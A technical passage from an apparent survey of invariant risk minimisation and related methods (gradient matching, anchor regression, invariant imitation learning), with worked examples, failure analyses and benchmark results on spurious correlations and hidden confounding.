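where D measures how far w is from being optimal in environment e, and λ sets how much that matters. An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and the best classifier for that environment, but it behaves badly. Let the features be X₁ and cX₂, and let w put a weight of 1 on the former and 0 on the latter. This w is optimal only if c = 0, so that X₂ is absent. With v = 10, the squared distance is 0.83 when c is 10, 1.65 when c is 1 and 83 when c is 0.1. As c shrinks, the best classifier needs an ever larger second weight to make up for it. The penalty therefore rises steeply towards the right answer and then drops to 0 exactly at c = 0, where gradient descent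 is unlikely to find it.

For a linear classifier and squared error, w is optimal when it satisfies the normal equations of regression, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY]. Arjovsky and colleagues define D as the squared difference between the two sides. In the example, D equals c²v², which falls smoothly to 0 as c does.

**The classifier becomes a fixed number.** Multiplying the features by 0.01 and the classifier by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes this penalty 10,000 times smaller. Training could therefore shrink the penalty without removing X₂. To prevent this, Arjovsky and colleagues fix the classifier w and train only Φ. They lose nothing, since Φ can absorb any rescaling. They prove that for linear predictors w can be the single number 1, in which case Φ outputs the prediction itself.

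**The penalty becomes a squared gradient.** If 1 is the best multiplier for the predictions in an environment, then a slight change to it does not reduce the error there, so the derivative of the error with respect to the multiplier is 0. This holds for any smooth convex loss, which gives the final form:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken with respect to w at w = 1

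For a rule aX₁ + bX₂ in the example, the derivative is

2[v(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b²]

At the pooled solution, the derivative is 0.59 in the environment with v = 10 and −0.59 in the one with v = 20. Shrinking the predictions slightly would reduce the error in the first environment, and enlarging them slightly would reduce it in the second. ERM stops there because the two derivatives add up to zero, whereas IRMv1 squares them before adding, so they cannot cancel.

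Only two rules make the derivative 0 in both environments. The part in square brackets has the form vA + b², and it can be 0 for two different values of v only if A and b are both 0. When b = 0, A equals a² − a, which is 0 only if a is 0 or 1. The rule with a = 0 always predicts 0, and the rule with a = 1 is the causal one. The causal rule has the lower error, so IRM selects it.

With a finite λ, IRMv1 only approximates this solution. Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code sets λ to the equivalent of 100,000. At that value, X₂ still has a weight of about 0.055 at the minimum for this example, because relying on X₂ a little reduces the error a lot and adds very little to the penalty. The weight is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of λ, so making λ a thousand times larger makes the weight about ten times smaller.

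The penalty is also non-convex. As the example shows, predicting 0 satisfies it as well as the causal rule does, and the result of training can depend on its starting point. Ahuja and colleagues avoid the penalty by giving each environment its own classifier and averaging the classifiers' outputs. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to reduce the error in its own environment. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the points where no single update can reduce an environment's error are exactly the invariant predictors, as long as sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. The result also holds for many non-linear classifiers.

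### When invariance in training carries over

A predictor that is invariant in the training environments might still fail in a new one. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a theorem for the linear case that rules this out under certain conditions. They suppose that

Y = Z₁γ + ε

where Z₁ stands for the causal features and ε for noise with mean 0. The model does not see Z₁ directly. It sees X, a linear mixture of Z₁ and other features Z₂, from which some linear function can recover Z₁. The other features may correlate with Z₁ and with the noise in any way. X₂ in the example is such a feature, and so is a brake light.

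If a linear representation then gives an invariant predictor in the training environments, that predictor is invariant in all environments that fit this description. The theorem has two main premises besides linearity.

**There must be enough diverse environments.** Two random halves of one dataset do not count as diverse, because they have the same distribution. With d inputs and a representation of rank r, meaning one that keeps r independent directions, the theorem needs more than d − r + d/r environments. For 20 inputs, that is more than 39 if r is 1 and more than 12 if r is 10. The environments must also be in "linear general position", which roughly means that each adds a new constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that almost every choice of input covariances satisfies this. But real environments are not arbitrary choices, and ten cities that differ only in their weather may add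 few new constraints.

For the two-input example, the theorem requires at least four environments, though two were enough to isolate the causal rule. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar theorem for non-linear representations such as neural networks.

**The noise in the target is independent of the causal features.** Hidden confounding breaks this premise. If a hidden variable affects both Z₁ and Y, as the wind does in the drone example, its effect on Y is part of ε, so ε is correlated with Z₁. A variable that only the expert saw can also break the premise if it influences the expert's action and correlates with the features that the imitator needs.

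A hidden variable that links Y only to the other features does no such damage. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested this case on text. A hidden coin flip influenced the label in the same way in every environment. It also determined which tell-tale words they inserted into the text, but how reliably it did so varied between environments. They tried this and two other kinds of spurious correlation on three datasets, and reversed the correlation for the test. IRM was more accurate than ERM in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 percentage points. On data like the training set, where the inserted words still helped predict the label, IRM was 2 to 12 points less accurate than ERM.

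Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRM with hidden variables that break the premise. In simulations with ten causal features and ten effects of the target, half of the set-ups included a hidden confounder that influenced the causes, the target and the effects. With three training environments of 1,000 samples each, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight set-ups. Invariant causal prediction tended to reject most of the true causes. The theorem does not cover the confounded set-ups, and IRM's smaller error does not mean that it recovered the causal weights there.

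### Colored MNIST

The experiment that made IRM well known uses MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues built a task in which colour predicts the label better than the shape of the digit does:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 0.25.
3. Choose one of two colours, red or green, to match the final label, but flip the colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

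The flipped labels are essential because, without them, a network could reach perfect accuracy from the digit's shape, and ordinary training would be less likely to make it rely on colour. The flips make shape right 75% of the time in every environment, while colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test. As in the example with X₁ and X₂, the better predictor in training is an effect of the target, and its reliability varies between environments.

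The networks' accuracies, in percent, were:

| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75 | 75 |

ERM relied mostly on colour. A rule that uses only colour is right 85% of the time in training, and no general rule can do better, so ERM's extra 2.4 points probably come from memorised images. IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher in the test. IRM had no information identifying colour as the problem, and used only the difference between colour's 80% and 90% accuracy in the two training environments.

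The greyscale network, which cannot use colour, scored about 6 points higher than IRM in the test. IRM's accuracy also fell by about 4 points between training and test, so it had probably not discarded colour completely. Arjovsky and colleagues found that the relationship between IRM's output and the label still differed slightly between environments, especially for extreme outputs. They suspect there were too few examples with extreme outputs to estimate the differences well.

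The task suits IRM because it has only one spurious feature, the reliability of that feature differs clearly between the training environments, and the labels are flipped at random, independently of the digit's shape, which is the causal feature. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that methods that match the distribution of features within each class could in principle solve the task equally well. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, now describes the evidence that IRM improves on ERM as limited.

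## When invariant risk minimisation fails, and what hidden confounding does to it

IRM can fail in three ways. A rule that is not invariant can satisfy its gradient penalty. There can be too few environments to expose every spurious feature. And a hidden variable can affect both the target and its causes, in which case even the causal rule fails IRM's test. More data from the same environments does not solve any of these problems.

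### A rule that passes the penalty without being invariant

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced each Colored MNIST image to two bits, X₁ and X₂. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ stands for the digit's shape and differs from Y with probability α. X₂ stands for the colour and differs from Y with probability β. Only β varies between environments.

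Consider rules that treat the two labels symmetrically, so that reversing both bits reverses the sign of the output. Such a rule φ has two free numbers: its output a when both bits are 1, and its output b when X₁ is 1 and X₂ is −1. With squared error, IRMv1's penalty is zero when the average of φ² equals the average of φY. For α = 0.1, this means

a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1)

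Both sides are linear in β. The equation can therefore hold in two different environments only if the terms containing β match and the remaining terms match too. The terms containing β give

(b − a)(0.8(a + b) − 1) = 0

so either a = b or a + b = 1.25.

If a = b, the rule ignores colour, and the remaining terms give a = 0 or a = 0.8. The correct invariant rule is a = 0.8, since Y averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 when X₁ is 1. If a + b = 1.25, the remaining terms give 0.956 and 0.294 for a and b, in either order. These rules use colour, but their penalty is zero for every value of β, so adding environments of this kind cannot rule them out.

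Among the rules with no penalty, IRM picks the one with the lowest training error. Kamath and colleagues trained on β = 0.2 and β = 0.25 and tested on β = 0.9. The errors in the table are half the mean squared error.

| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Correct invariant rule | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Rule that the penalty selects | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

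The selected rule does worse in the test than the ERM rule. As λ increases, IRMv1's solution moves steadily from the ERM rule towards the selected rule and relies more on colour.

The penalty misses the problem because it checks only whether multiplying every prediction by the same number would reduce the error. The output of 0.956 is slightly too high in both training environments and the output of 0.294 is too low, and the two effects cancel. The rule fails IRM's full definition, which allows the classifier to adjust each output separately, because when X₁ is 1 and X₂ is −1, Y averages 0.38 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other.

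The original Colored MNIST task happens to avoid this failure because it has α = 0.25, which makes the extra condition a + b = 2, and that has no real solution. The same algebra shows that the extra rules exist only if α is below about 0.146, so in this family of tasks the penalty fails when the causal feature is *more* reliable.

When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with the harder settings, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test error. The failure was clearer in networks that processed shape and colour separately. Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen IRM's settings for the original task partly by performance in the test environment, an advantage ERM did not get. Kamath and colleagues question this method. When they instead picked the IRMv1 network with the best training objective, it did notably worse in the test environment than always predicting 0, even on the original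 task.

Choosing λ is part of the difficulty. In finite samples, chance differences between environments keep any useful rule from being exactly invariant. In an example with three environments, changing the flip probabilities by at most 0.005 left the rule that always predicts 0 as the only invariant one. So λ has to be large enough to enforce invariance but small enough not to penalise chance differences, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to set it.

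Even the full version of IRM can choose a poor rule when several rules are invariant. In another of their examples, one invariant rule has an error of 0.47 in every environment, and the other's error ranges from 0.455 to 0.5. If the second rule has the lower error in all the training environments, IRM selects it, although the first has the lower worst-case error.

### Too few environments

The two-bit task has only one spurious feature, and two environments were enough to identify every invariant rule in it. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) derives how many environments IRM needs when there are more spurious features.

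In their model, the label y is 1 or −1. The causal features have the same distribution given y in every environment. Each of the d_e spurious features equals y times some mean, plus normally distributed noise, and the means and the noise level vary between environments. The classifier receives a mixture of all the features, from which it could in principle recover each one.

If the mixture is linear and there is unlimited data, the best solution to IRM's constrained problem is the correct invariant rule if and only if the number of environments is greater than d_e. (This assumes that the environments are not degenerate, for instance that no spurious means are combinations of the others.)

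A small example shows why fewer environments are not enough. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1, and two spurious features have noise of variance 1. Their means are 2y and y in one training environment and y and 2y in the other. Each feature's relationship to the label changes, but the sum of the features has mean 3y and variance 2 in both environments. The same classifier on the sum is therefore best in both, and it is right 98% of the time if the labels are equally common. In a new environment where the means are −y and −2y, it is right 2% of the time.

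IRM's constraint does not rule out the sum, and using it lowers the training error. Adding the third environment to training would rule out the sum and every other combination of the two features. But when there are at least as many spurious features as training environments, some combination of them always satisfies the constraint. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if this combination is informative enough, a rule that uses no causal features can beat the correct rule in training.

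Their required number of environments is exact and lower than the one in Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem. It is still hard to meet with photographs or robot recordings, which can easily have more spurious features than there are environments.

If the mixture is non-linear, even a tiny penalty guarantees little. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a rule that uses only the causal features for inputs near the training data and all features elsewhere. With 100 spurious features, it can agree with the correct rule on all but about 4 in a million training examples, so its penalty is almost zero. But in an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like ERM on nearly every example. If the spurious correlations reverse there and are strong enough, it is wrong at least about 97% of the time.

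This proves that such a rule exists, but not that training will find it. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can in effect memorise them. Their result for finite sets of inputs and labels is more encouraging. If the probabilities are an analytic function of the environment's parameters, meaning that a power series can describe them, then almost any two environments are enough to identify the rules that are invariant across all environments. Continuity alone is not enough, because the probabilities could follow a different pattern outside the range of the training environments. This result applies to IRM's full definition, and the version for the linear classifiers that IRMv1 uses needs a continuum of environments.

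### When a hidden variable affects both the cause and the target

In the examples so far, the causal rule was invariant and IRM missed it or preferred another. A confounder between the target and its own cause is worse, because the causal rule then does not satisfy IRM's constraint. Let

X = H + E

Y = X + H + N

where H is hidden and has variance 1, E has variance v, and N is noise. All three are independent with mean 0. This is the drone example again, with H as the wind and the pilot's response set to 1. The causal slope is 1, because raising X by one unit from outside raises Y by one unit.

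The slope that predicts best is

E[XY] / E[X²] = (2 + v) / (1 + v) = 1 + 1/(1 + v)

The best predictor of Y from X has a coefficient of 1.5 in an environment where v is 1 and 1.33 in one where v is 2. As v grows, more of the variation in X comes from E, so X becomes a weaker sign of H. The best predictor therefore changes between environments even though the mechanism that produces Y stays the same.

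For a rule with slope b, the derivative in IRMv1's penalty is 2b(2b − 3) in the first environment and 2b(3b − 4) in the second. Both are zero only if b is 0, so the only linear rule that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores X. With a very large λ, training that starts from a slope above about 0.7 gets stuck near 1.38, and training that starts below that goes to 0. ERM on the pooled data gives 1.4, so neither method finds the slope of 1.

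A different condition does find it. The covariance between the input and the residual, Y − bX, is

- 3 − 2b if v is 1
- 4 − 3b if v is 2

Ordinary regression sets the covariance between the residual and X to zero, and IRM tries to do so in every environment at once. But at the causal slope the residual is H + N, and its covariance with X is the variance of H, which is 1 in both environments. Requiring the two covariances to be equal, rather than zero, gives 3 − 2b = 4 − 3b, so b = 1, which is the causal slope.

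### Matching gradients across environments

Bellot and van der Schaar (2022) turned this condition into a training method in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*. With squared error, the covariance between input and residual is proportional to the gradient of the loss. They prove that this gradient, at the causal parameters, is the same in every environment, though generally not zero, if the variables combine additively and only the independent noise in the inputs changes between environments. If only one set of parameters makes the gradients equal, it is the causal one.

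Their method, derivative invariant risk minimisation (DIRM), minimises

average loss + λ × variance of the gradient across environments

With λ = 0 this is ERM, and as λ grows it approaches the causal solution if the environments differ enough.

They compare it with IRM and with risk extrapolation (REx), a variant of IRM that penalises differences in the loss itself. REx also finds the causal slope in the example above. The loss depends on v only through the term (1 − b)²(1 + v), so equal losses require b = 1. But REx fails when the noise in the target varies between environments. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example with one cause and one effect, the causal rule has errors of 10 and 20, so REx rejects it in favour of the linear rule with equal errors in both environments. That rule predicts Y from its effect alone and always has an error of 1.

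Bellot and van der Schaar simulated a target with one cause and one effect, in two environments. Each pair in the table gives the weight on the effect, then the weight on the cause.

| | Hidden confounder | No hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| ERM | 0.91, −1.02 | 0.50, −0.60 |
| IRM | 0.75, −0.76 | 0.01, 0.98 |
| REx | 0.14, 0.62 | not reported |
| DIRM | 0.01, 0.95 | 0.02, 0.96 |

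Without the confounder, IRM recovered the causal weights. With it, IRM gave the cause a negative weight, as ERM did. (The printed equations cannot be exactly the ones they simulated, because with the confounder switched on they make the target always 0. The pattern agrees with the calculation above, but the individual weights need some caution.)

This is consistent with Arjovsky and colleagues' simulations with hidden confounders, which showed only that IRM had smaller errors than the methods they compared it with. Bellot and van der Schaar tested whether IRM recovers the true weights and found that it does not, although it came closer than ERM in their simulation too. IRM probably comes closer because much of ERM's error comes from relying on effects of the target, and IRM can reduce that reliance even if it cannot remove the bias in the weight on the cause.

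How the environments differ also matters. If the variances of H and E both double, the best slope stays at 1.5, so there is an invariant rule for IRM to find, but it isn't the causal one. Gradient matching also gives 1.5. If only the variance of H doubles, gradient matching gives a slope of 2, which is further from the truth than ERM's 1.6. Gradient matching therefore relies on an assumption much like the one behind instruments, namely that whatever changes between environments does not change the hidden variable.

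Bellot and van der Schaar also tested the methods on medical data. In the pneumonia task, most of the pneumonia X-rays came from one hospital dataset in training and from another in the test. In the survival task, they created a confounder by removing the patients' ages, and tested on a study not in the training data. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| | Pneumonia from X-rays | Parkinson's disease from speech | Survival after heart failure |
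|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.7 | 62.8 | 75.4 |
| IRM | 58.6 | 71.4 | 75.6 |
| REx | 57.7 | 72.5 | 75.1 |
| DIRM | 63.1 | 72.4 | 77.6 |

Only the survival task has a known hidden confounder, and DIRM leads there by about two points, with standard deviations of about one point. On the X-rays, all the methods scored between 84% and 92% in training, so even the best of them lost more than 20 points in the test.

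### Anchor regression

An engineer who expects only moderate changes may prefer to keep some of the predictive power that comes from the confounder. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) offers a compromise between ordinary regression and regression with an instrument.

The method needs an anchor A, a variable that influences the system without being influenced by it, such as a label for the environment. It splits the residual into the part that a linear function of A can predict and the rest, and minimises

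E[(rest)²] + γ E[(part predicted from A)²]

When γ is 0, this is the same as adjusting for A. When γ is 1, it is ordinary regression. As γ grows, the solution approaches two-stage regression with A as the instrument.

In their example, A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

where H and both noise terms have variance 1. For a slope of b, the part of the residual that A predicts is (1 − b)A. Minimising the objective gives

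b = 1 + 2/(2 + γ)

so b is 2 if γ is 0, 1.67 if γ is 1, 1.29 if γ is 5, and close to 1, the causal slope, if γ is very large.

Now suppose that in a new environment A no longer varies and something shifts X by a fixed amount t. The mean squared errors are:

| | No shift | t = 1.8 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for A (γ = 0) | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| Ordinary regression (γ = 1) | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
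| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Causal slope | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal slope has the same error whatever the shift, but it is the worst choice when there is no shift. Anchor regression with γ = 5 has a lower error until t reaches about 3.5.

In a linear model, the objective equals the largest mean squared error over shifts in the directions in which A moved the variables during training, up to √γ times the size of those movements. In the example, γ = 5 therefore minimises the worst-case error for shifts in X of up to √5, or about 2.2. Unlike λ in IRM, γ has a concrete meaning, so an engineer can set it from the size of the shifts they expect.

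The anchor doesn't have to be a valid instrument. It may affect Y or the hidden variable directly, and the guarantee then covers shifts in those variables too. In that case a large γ no longer recovers the causal slope, but the causal slope offers little protection against shifts in a hidden variable. In the example, shifting H by t adds 4t² to the causal rule's error but only 1.8t² to that of ordinary regression, because ordinary regression's larger slope partly accounts for H.

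Anchor regression cannot protect against changes in directions that A never moved. It also uses only shifts in averages. In the earlier example, the environments differ in the variance of E, and the environment label does not predict the residual, so every positive value of γ gives ERM's slope of 1.4. Gradient matching uses the change in variance and gives a slope of 1.

Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, extend the method to anchors that the engineer can measure only with noise. In their medical example, the anchor is a patient's socioeconomic status, which affects both present health and later outcomes. With a single noisy measurement, the guarantee covers a smaller set of changes. If half of the measurement's variance is noise, a penalty meant to cover five times the anchor's usual variance covers only three times. The engineer generally can't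 tell how much protection is lost, because the data don't show how noisy the measurement is. A second measurement with independent noise restores the full guarantee if both measurements respond to every direction in which the anchor varies.

### Which changes IRM can handle

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies when IRM should beat ERM. Its confounder is the harmless kind, which links the target only to a spurious feature.

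If the relationship between all the inputs and the target is the same in every environment, and only the inputs' distribution changes, IRM and ERM approach the same solution and need similar amounts of data. IRM has an advantage when some inputs are effects of the target, or when a hidden variable links them to it. ERM then stays biased however much data it gets, whereas IRM approaches the correct rule if there are enough varied environments. When the target is a polynomial function of its causes, the number of environments IRM needs is of the order of nᵖ, where n is the number of inputs and p is the polynomial's degree, so ten inputs and a cubic could require about a thousand.

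Ahuja and colleagues tested this on versions of Colored MNIST. In one version, the colour depends on whether the label was flipped, not on the label itself. Combining colour with shape lets a network undo most of the flips in training, but in the test environment the colour gives the wrong correction 90% of the time. ERM's test error was about 0.7 and IRM's about 0.45. An ideal invariant rule would have an error of 0.25, and guessing would have 0.5, so IRM avoided ERM's mistake but learned little that was useful. They suggest that IRM may need more data here than in the original task, where colour depends on the label. When they created the correlation by selecting which images to include, and the labels had no noise, neither method was clearly better.

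Grunenwald and colleagues analysed more closely what may change about such a confounder. For the hidden coin U in their text experiments, which affects the label Y and, through a proxy, the inserted words, they distinguish three kinds of change between environments:

- The reliability of the proxy changes, as in their experiments. IRM remains valid, because the average label for a given text content stays the same.
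- The strength of U's effect on the label changes. This breaks IRM's assumption, since the rule that produces the label is no longer the same. They state that IRM systematically fails to find a robust predictor in this case.
- U becomes more or less common. The causal mechanisms stay the same, but the best predictor may change. Suppose that Y is 1 with probability 0.8 if U is 1 and 0.2 if U is 0, and that the proxy is wrong 10% of the time. When the proxy is 1, Y is 1 with probability 0.74 if U is 1 half the time, but only 0.5 if U is 1 a tenth of the time. IRM can then succeed only if the text contains enough other information whose link to the label is stable.

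When the label produces the text, a change in how common each label is causes a similar problem. If thrillers become rarer, the same plot description is less likely to belong to a thriller, even if the way thrillers are described hasn't changed. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this by keeping the labels balanced.

### IRM against ordinary training

Ahuja and colleagues' analysis helps to explain why IRM has often disappointed on standard benchmarks, where nobody has arranged for a spurious correlation to vary between environments. Kamath and colleagues report that in the best-known comparison, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed (2020), ERM with the network architectures and data augmentation of the time performed as well as the best specialised methods. Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM also showed no consistent advantage on WILDS, a 2021 benchmark with naturally occurring changes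 in the data. They also describe an earlier study of language inference in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, but did better when the researchers built environments that differed in a known bias.

Their own 2026 study uses environments built that way. The three tasks were to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, to sort AG News articles into four topics, and to tell thrillers from romances by their IMDB plot descriptions. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ERM, then IRM, on test data where the spurious correlation was reversed.

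| Source of the spurious correlation | Amazon | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label determines the inserted words | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| A hidden coin affects both | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection of the training examples | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

Making the labels noisier hurt ERM much more than IRM. On IMDB, with words that depended on the label, ERM's accuracy fell from 52% to 8% as the share of noisy labels rose from 0 to 25%, while IRM's rose slightly, from 69% to 74%. Small differences between the training environments were often enough to make IRM start discarding the spurious feature, though larger differences generally helped.

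The experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues favour IRM in some ways. They trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, DistilBERT, and that layer could not learn the kind of non-linear rule that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed. Each task had one planted spurious feature and two environments. They also chose λ by accuracy on data where the spurious correlation was reversed, and an engineer would not have such data before deployment.

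The results for the hidden coin are the least certain. In the paper's table for the λ search, ERM is more accurate than every version of IRM in all the tests with a hidden coin, which contradicts the paper's text and main results. The figures in those rows may come from data like the training set, but the paper does not explain the contradiction.

Another experiment used a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession, in Bias in Bios, a collection of 397,000 short biographies. The classifier had to tell apart two professions, one mostly male and one mostly female. The person's gender matched the profession's majority gender in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. Over ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy was 43% for ERM and 79% for IRM. The gain was largest for professions with similar biographies, where a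 classifier has more reason to rely on gender. But on attorneys and paralegals, IRM reached 47%, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 8% for ERM.

Suppressing a correlation can also remove useful information. In another test, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into 5% of film reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. ERM was 87% accurate when the name matched the review's sentiment and 57% when it didn't. With λ = 100, IRM scored 73% and 67%. But on reviews without an inserted name, IRM was 72% accurate, against 76% for ERM, perhaps because the language model had already learned associations with the names in its earlier training. With λ = 10, IRM was slightly more accurate than ERM over the whole test set, 74.5% against 73.9%, but it still relied heavily on the names.

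## Invariance used in imitation learning

To apply invariance to imitation learning, an engineer treats the expert's action a as the target and looks for features s of the observation such that P(a | s) is the same in every environment. This requires all the experts to follow one rule that depends only on s. Everything else in the observation can change, as brake lights do between two fleets of cars.

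The requirement fails if the experts differ. Suppose drivers in one city correct a drift of s by steering a = s, and drivers in another city steer a = 2s. For a cloned policy that steers bs, the derivative in IRMv1's penalty is proportional to b(b − 1) in the first city and b(b − 2) in the second. Both are zero only if b is 0, so the only linear policy that satisfies IRM's constraint never steers. Ordinary cloning on equal amounts of data from both cities gives b = 1.5, which matches neither group but keeps the car on the road.

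### Separating shared features from noise

In *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023) designed a method for experts who do follow one rule. It learns from recordings, without rewards or practice. They assume that each observation is a mixture of shared features s, which determine the expert's action, and noise features η, which differ between environments. They also assume no hidden confounders and that the differences between environments do not affect s.

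One encoder computes s for all environments, and a separate encoder for each environment computes η. Training combines five objectives:

- A classifier tries to work out from s which environment an observation came from, and the shared encoder learns to keep it guessing.
- Further networks predict the next observation from s, η and the action, so that the features keep the information needed to describe how the environment changes.
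- An independence penalty reduces the mutual information between s and η, so that noise does not leak into the shared features.
- The policy learns to predict the expert's action from s, as in ordinary cloning.
- An energy term keeps the imitator near the states the expert visited.

The energy term uses a function E(x) that is low for observations like the expert's and high for others. For each recorded observation, the policy chooses an action, the learned networks predict the next observation, and training adjusts the policy to lower the predicted observation's energy. This discourages the small errors that lead a cloned policy into unfamiliar states, although the prediction covers only one step.

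The classifier makes this method stricter than IRM. IRM allows a cause's distribution to vary across environments as long as the cause's relationship with the target stays the same, but this method also requires the distribution of s to stay the same. If one city has more pedestrians than another, seeing a pedestrian helps identify the city, so the classifier objective pushes the encoder to discard that information.

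Bica and colleagues tested the method on three small control tasks and the Atari game BeamRider. In the control tasks, they added copies of three state variables to the observations. They multiplied the copies by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other, and by random numbers between −1 and 1 in the tests. In BeamRider, they rotated the screen by 10 degrees to the left or right for training and left it upright for the test. With 1 to 20 demonstrations from each training environment, their method consistently scored higher in the test environments than cloning and three other offline methods. When they removed one objective at a time on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, performance fell most without the classifier.

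Adding IRMv1's penalty to the rival methods generally did not help, and it made training less stable. One possible reason is that a trained agent's actions are highly predictable. If a policy predicts every recorded action perfectly, rescaling its output cannot reduce the error, so the penalty is zero whatever features the policy uses. Colored MNIST avoids this because a quarter of its labels are randomly flipped. In the control tasks, a rule based on the sign of a copied variable works equally well in both training environments because their multipliers, 1 and 2, are both positive, but a negative multiplier reverses it. The classifier cannot rule out such a rule because the environment cannot be identified from the sign.

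Bica and colleagues name the lack of theoretical error bounds as a limitation. *Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Generalization in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, by Lu, Hernández Lobato and Schoelkopf, offers guarantees for a related framework, under assumptions about how the environments change.

The healthcare experiment used hourly intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database, with 2,000 patients in each of three environments. The imitator predicted whether clinicians would put a patient on a ventilator. Bica and colleagues added 20 variables that matched the clinicians' decision with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.8 in the test environment. Their method's predictions matched the clinicians' decisions in 85.5% of test cases, compared with 78.3% for cloning, 79.1% for cloning with IRMv1 and 79.4% for the best other method.

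Taken literally, those probabilities describe a very strong correlation, because a variable that matches a yes-or-no decision only 10% of the time predicts the opposite decision 90% of the time. A clone that relied on 20 such variables would have been wrong most of the time in the test. Plain cloning did much better than that, so it probably made little use of them, or the correlation was weaker than described. The score measures agreement with clinicians, not patient outcomes.

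### How a better imitator misleads the discriminator

In adversarial imitation, the discriminator may tell the expert from the imitator by features that have nothing to do with the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that this gets worse as the imitator improves. Let r be the features that reflect how well the task is going, and n the irrelevant ones, such as the colour of the robot's gripper. If r and n are independent within each source of data, the best discriminator satisfies

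D / (1 − D) = [p_E(r) / p_A(r)] × [p_E(n) / p_A(n)]

where p_E and p_A are the frequencies in the expert's and the imitator's data. Early in training, the first ratio varies widely, so the reward distinguishes good behaviour from bad. As the imitator approaches the expert's behaviour, that ratio approaches 1 and the second one dominates. The imitator often has no control over n, so its reward stops depending on what it does.

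Their method, TRAIL, uses two constraining sets, one of expert observations and one of imitator observations, chosen so that only irrelevant features can tell them apart. The first few frames of each episode meet this condition. Neither the expert nor the imitator has done anything yet, so any systematic difference must come from something else, such as the camera or the arrangement of objects. The discriminator maximises

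G(expert, imitator) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] G(early expert, early imitator)

where G is the usual objective, the log-likelihood of the correct labels. The factor 1[accuracy ≥ ½] is 1 when the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly and 0 otherwise. Training therefore makes it unlearn whatever distinguishes the early frames, and the engineer never has to list the irrelevant features.

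Żołna and colleagues used the first 10 frames as the constraining set, though any number from 1 to 20 worked well. Running a random policy in both the expert's and the imitator's set-up gave equally good constraining sets but required collecting extra data. They also ended practice episodes early once the imitator seemed to be succeeding, so that success would still distinguish the expert from the imitator.

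In tests on simulated robot arms with 100 human demonstrations per task, TRAIL matched the human experts at lifting a block, stacking blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block, but ordinary adversarial imitation did not. A further test added two extra blocks to the scene in the lifting task. The table gives approximate rewards out of 200.

| | Lifting | Lifting with two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
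| Adversarial imitation with shortened episodes | 165 | 30 |
| TRAIL | 155 | 180 |
| TRAIL without random changes to the images | 165 | 10 |

The ordinary discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of the 100 demonstrations. Two checks support this explanation. The ordinary method did much better when practice episodes began from the layouts in the demonstrations. When Żołna and colleagues gave its discriminator 25 new demonstrations, it classified them as the imitator's, whereas TRAIL's discriminator scored new and old demonstrations alike. The last row of the table shows that TRAIL also needed random changes to brightness, cropping and so on.

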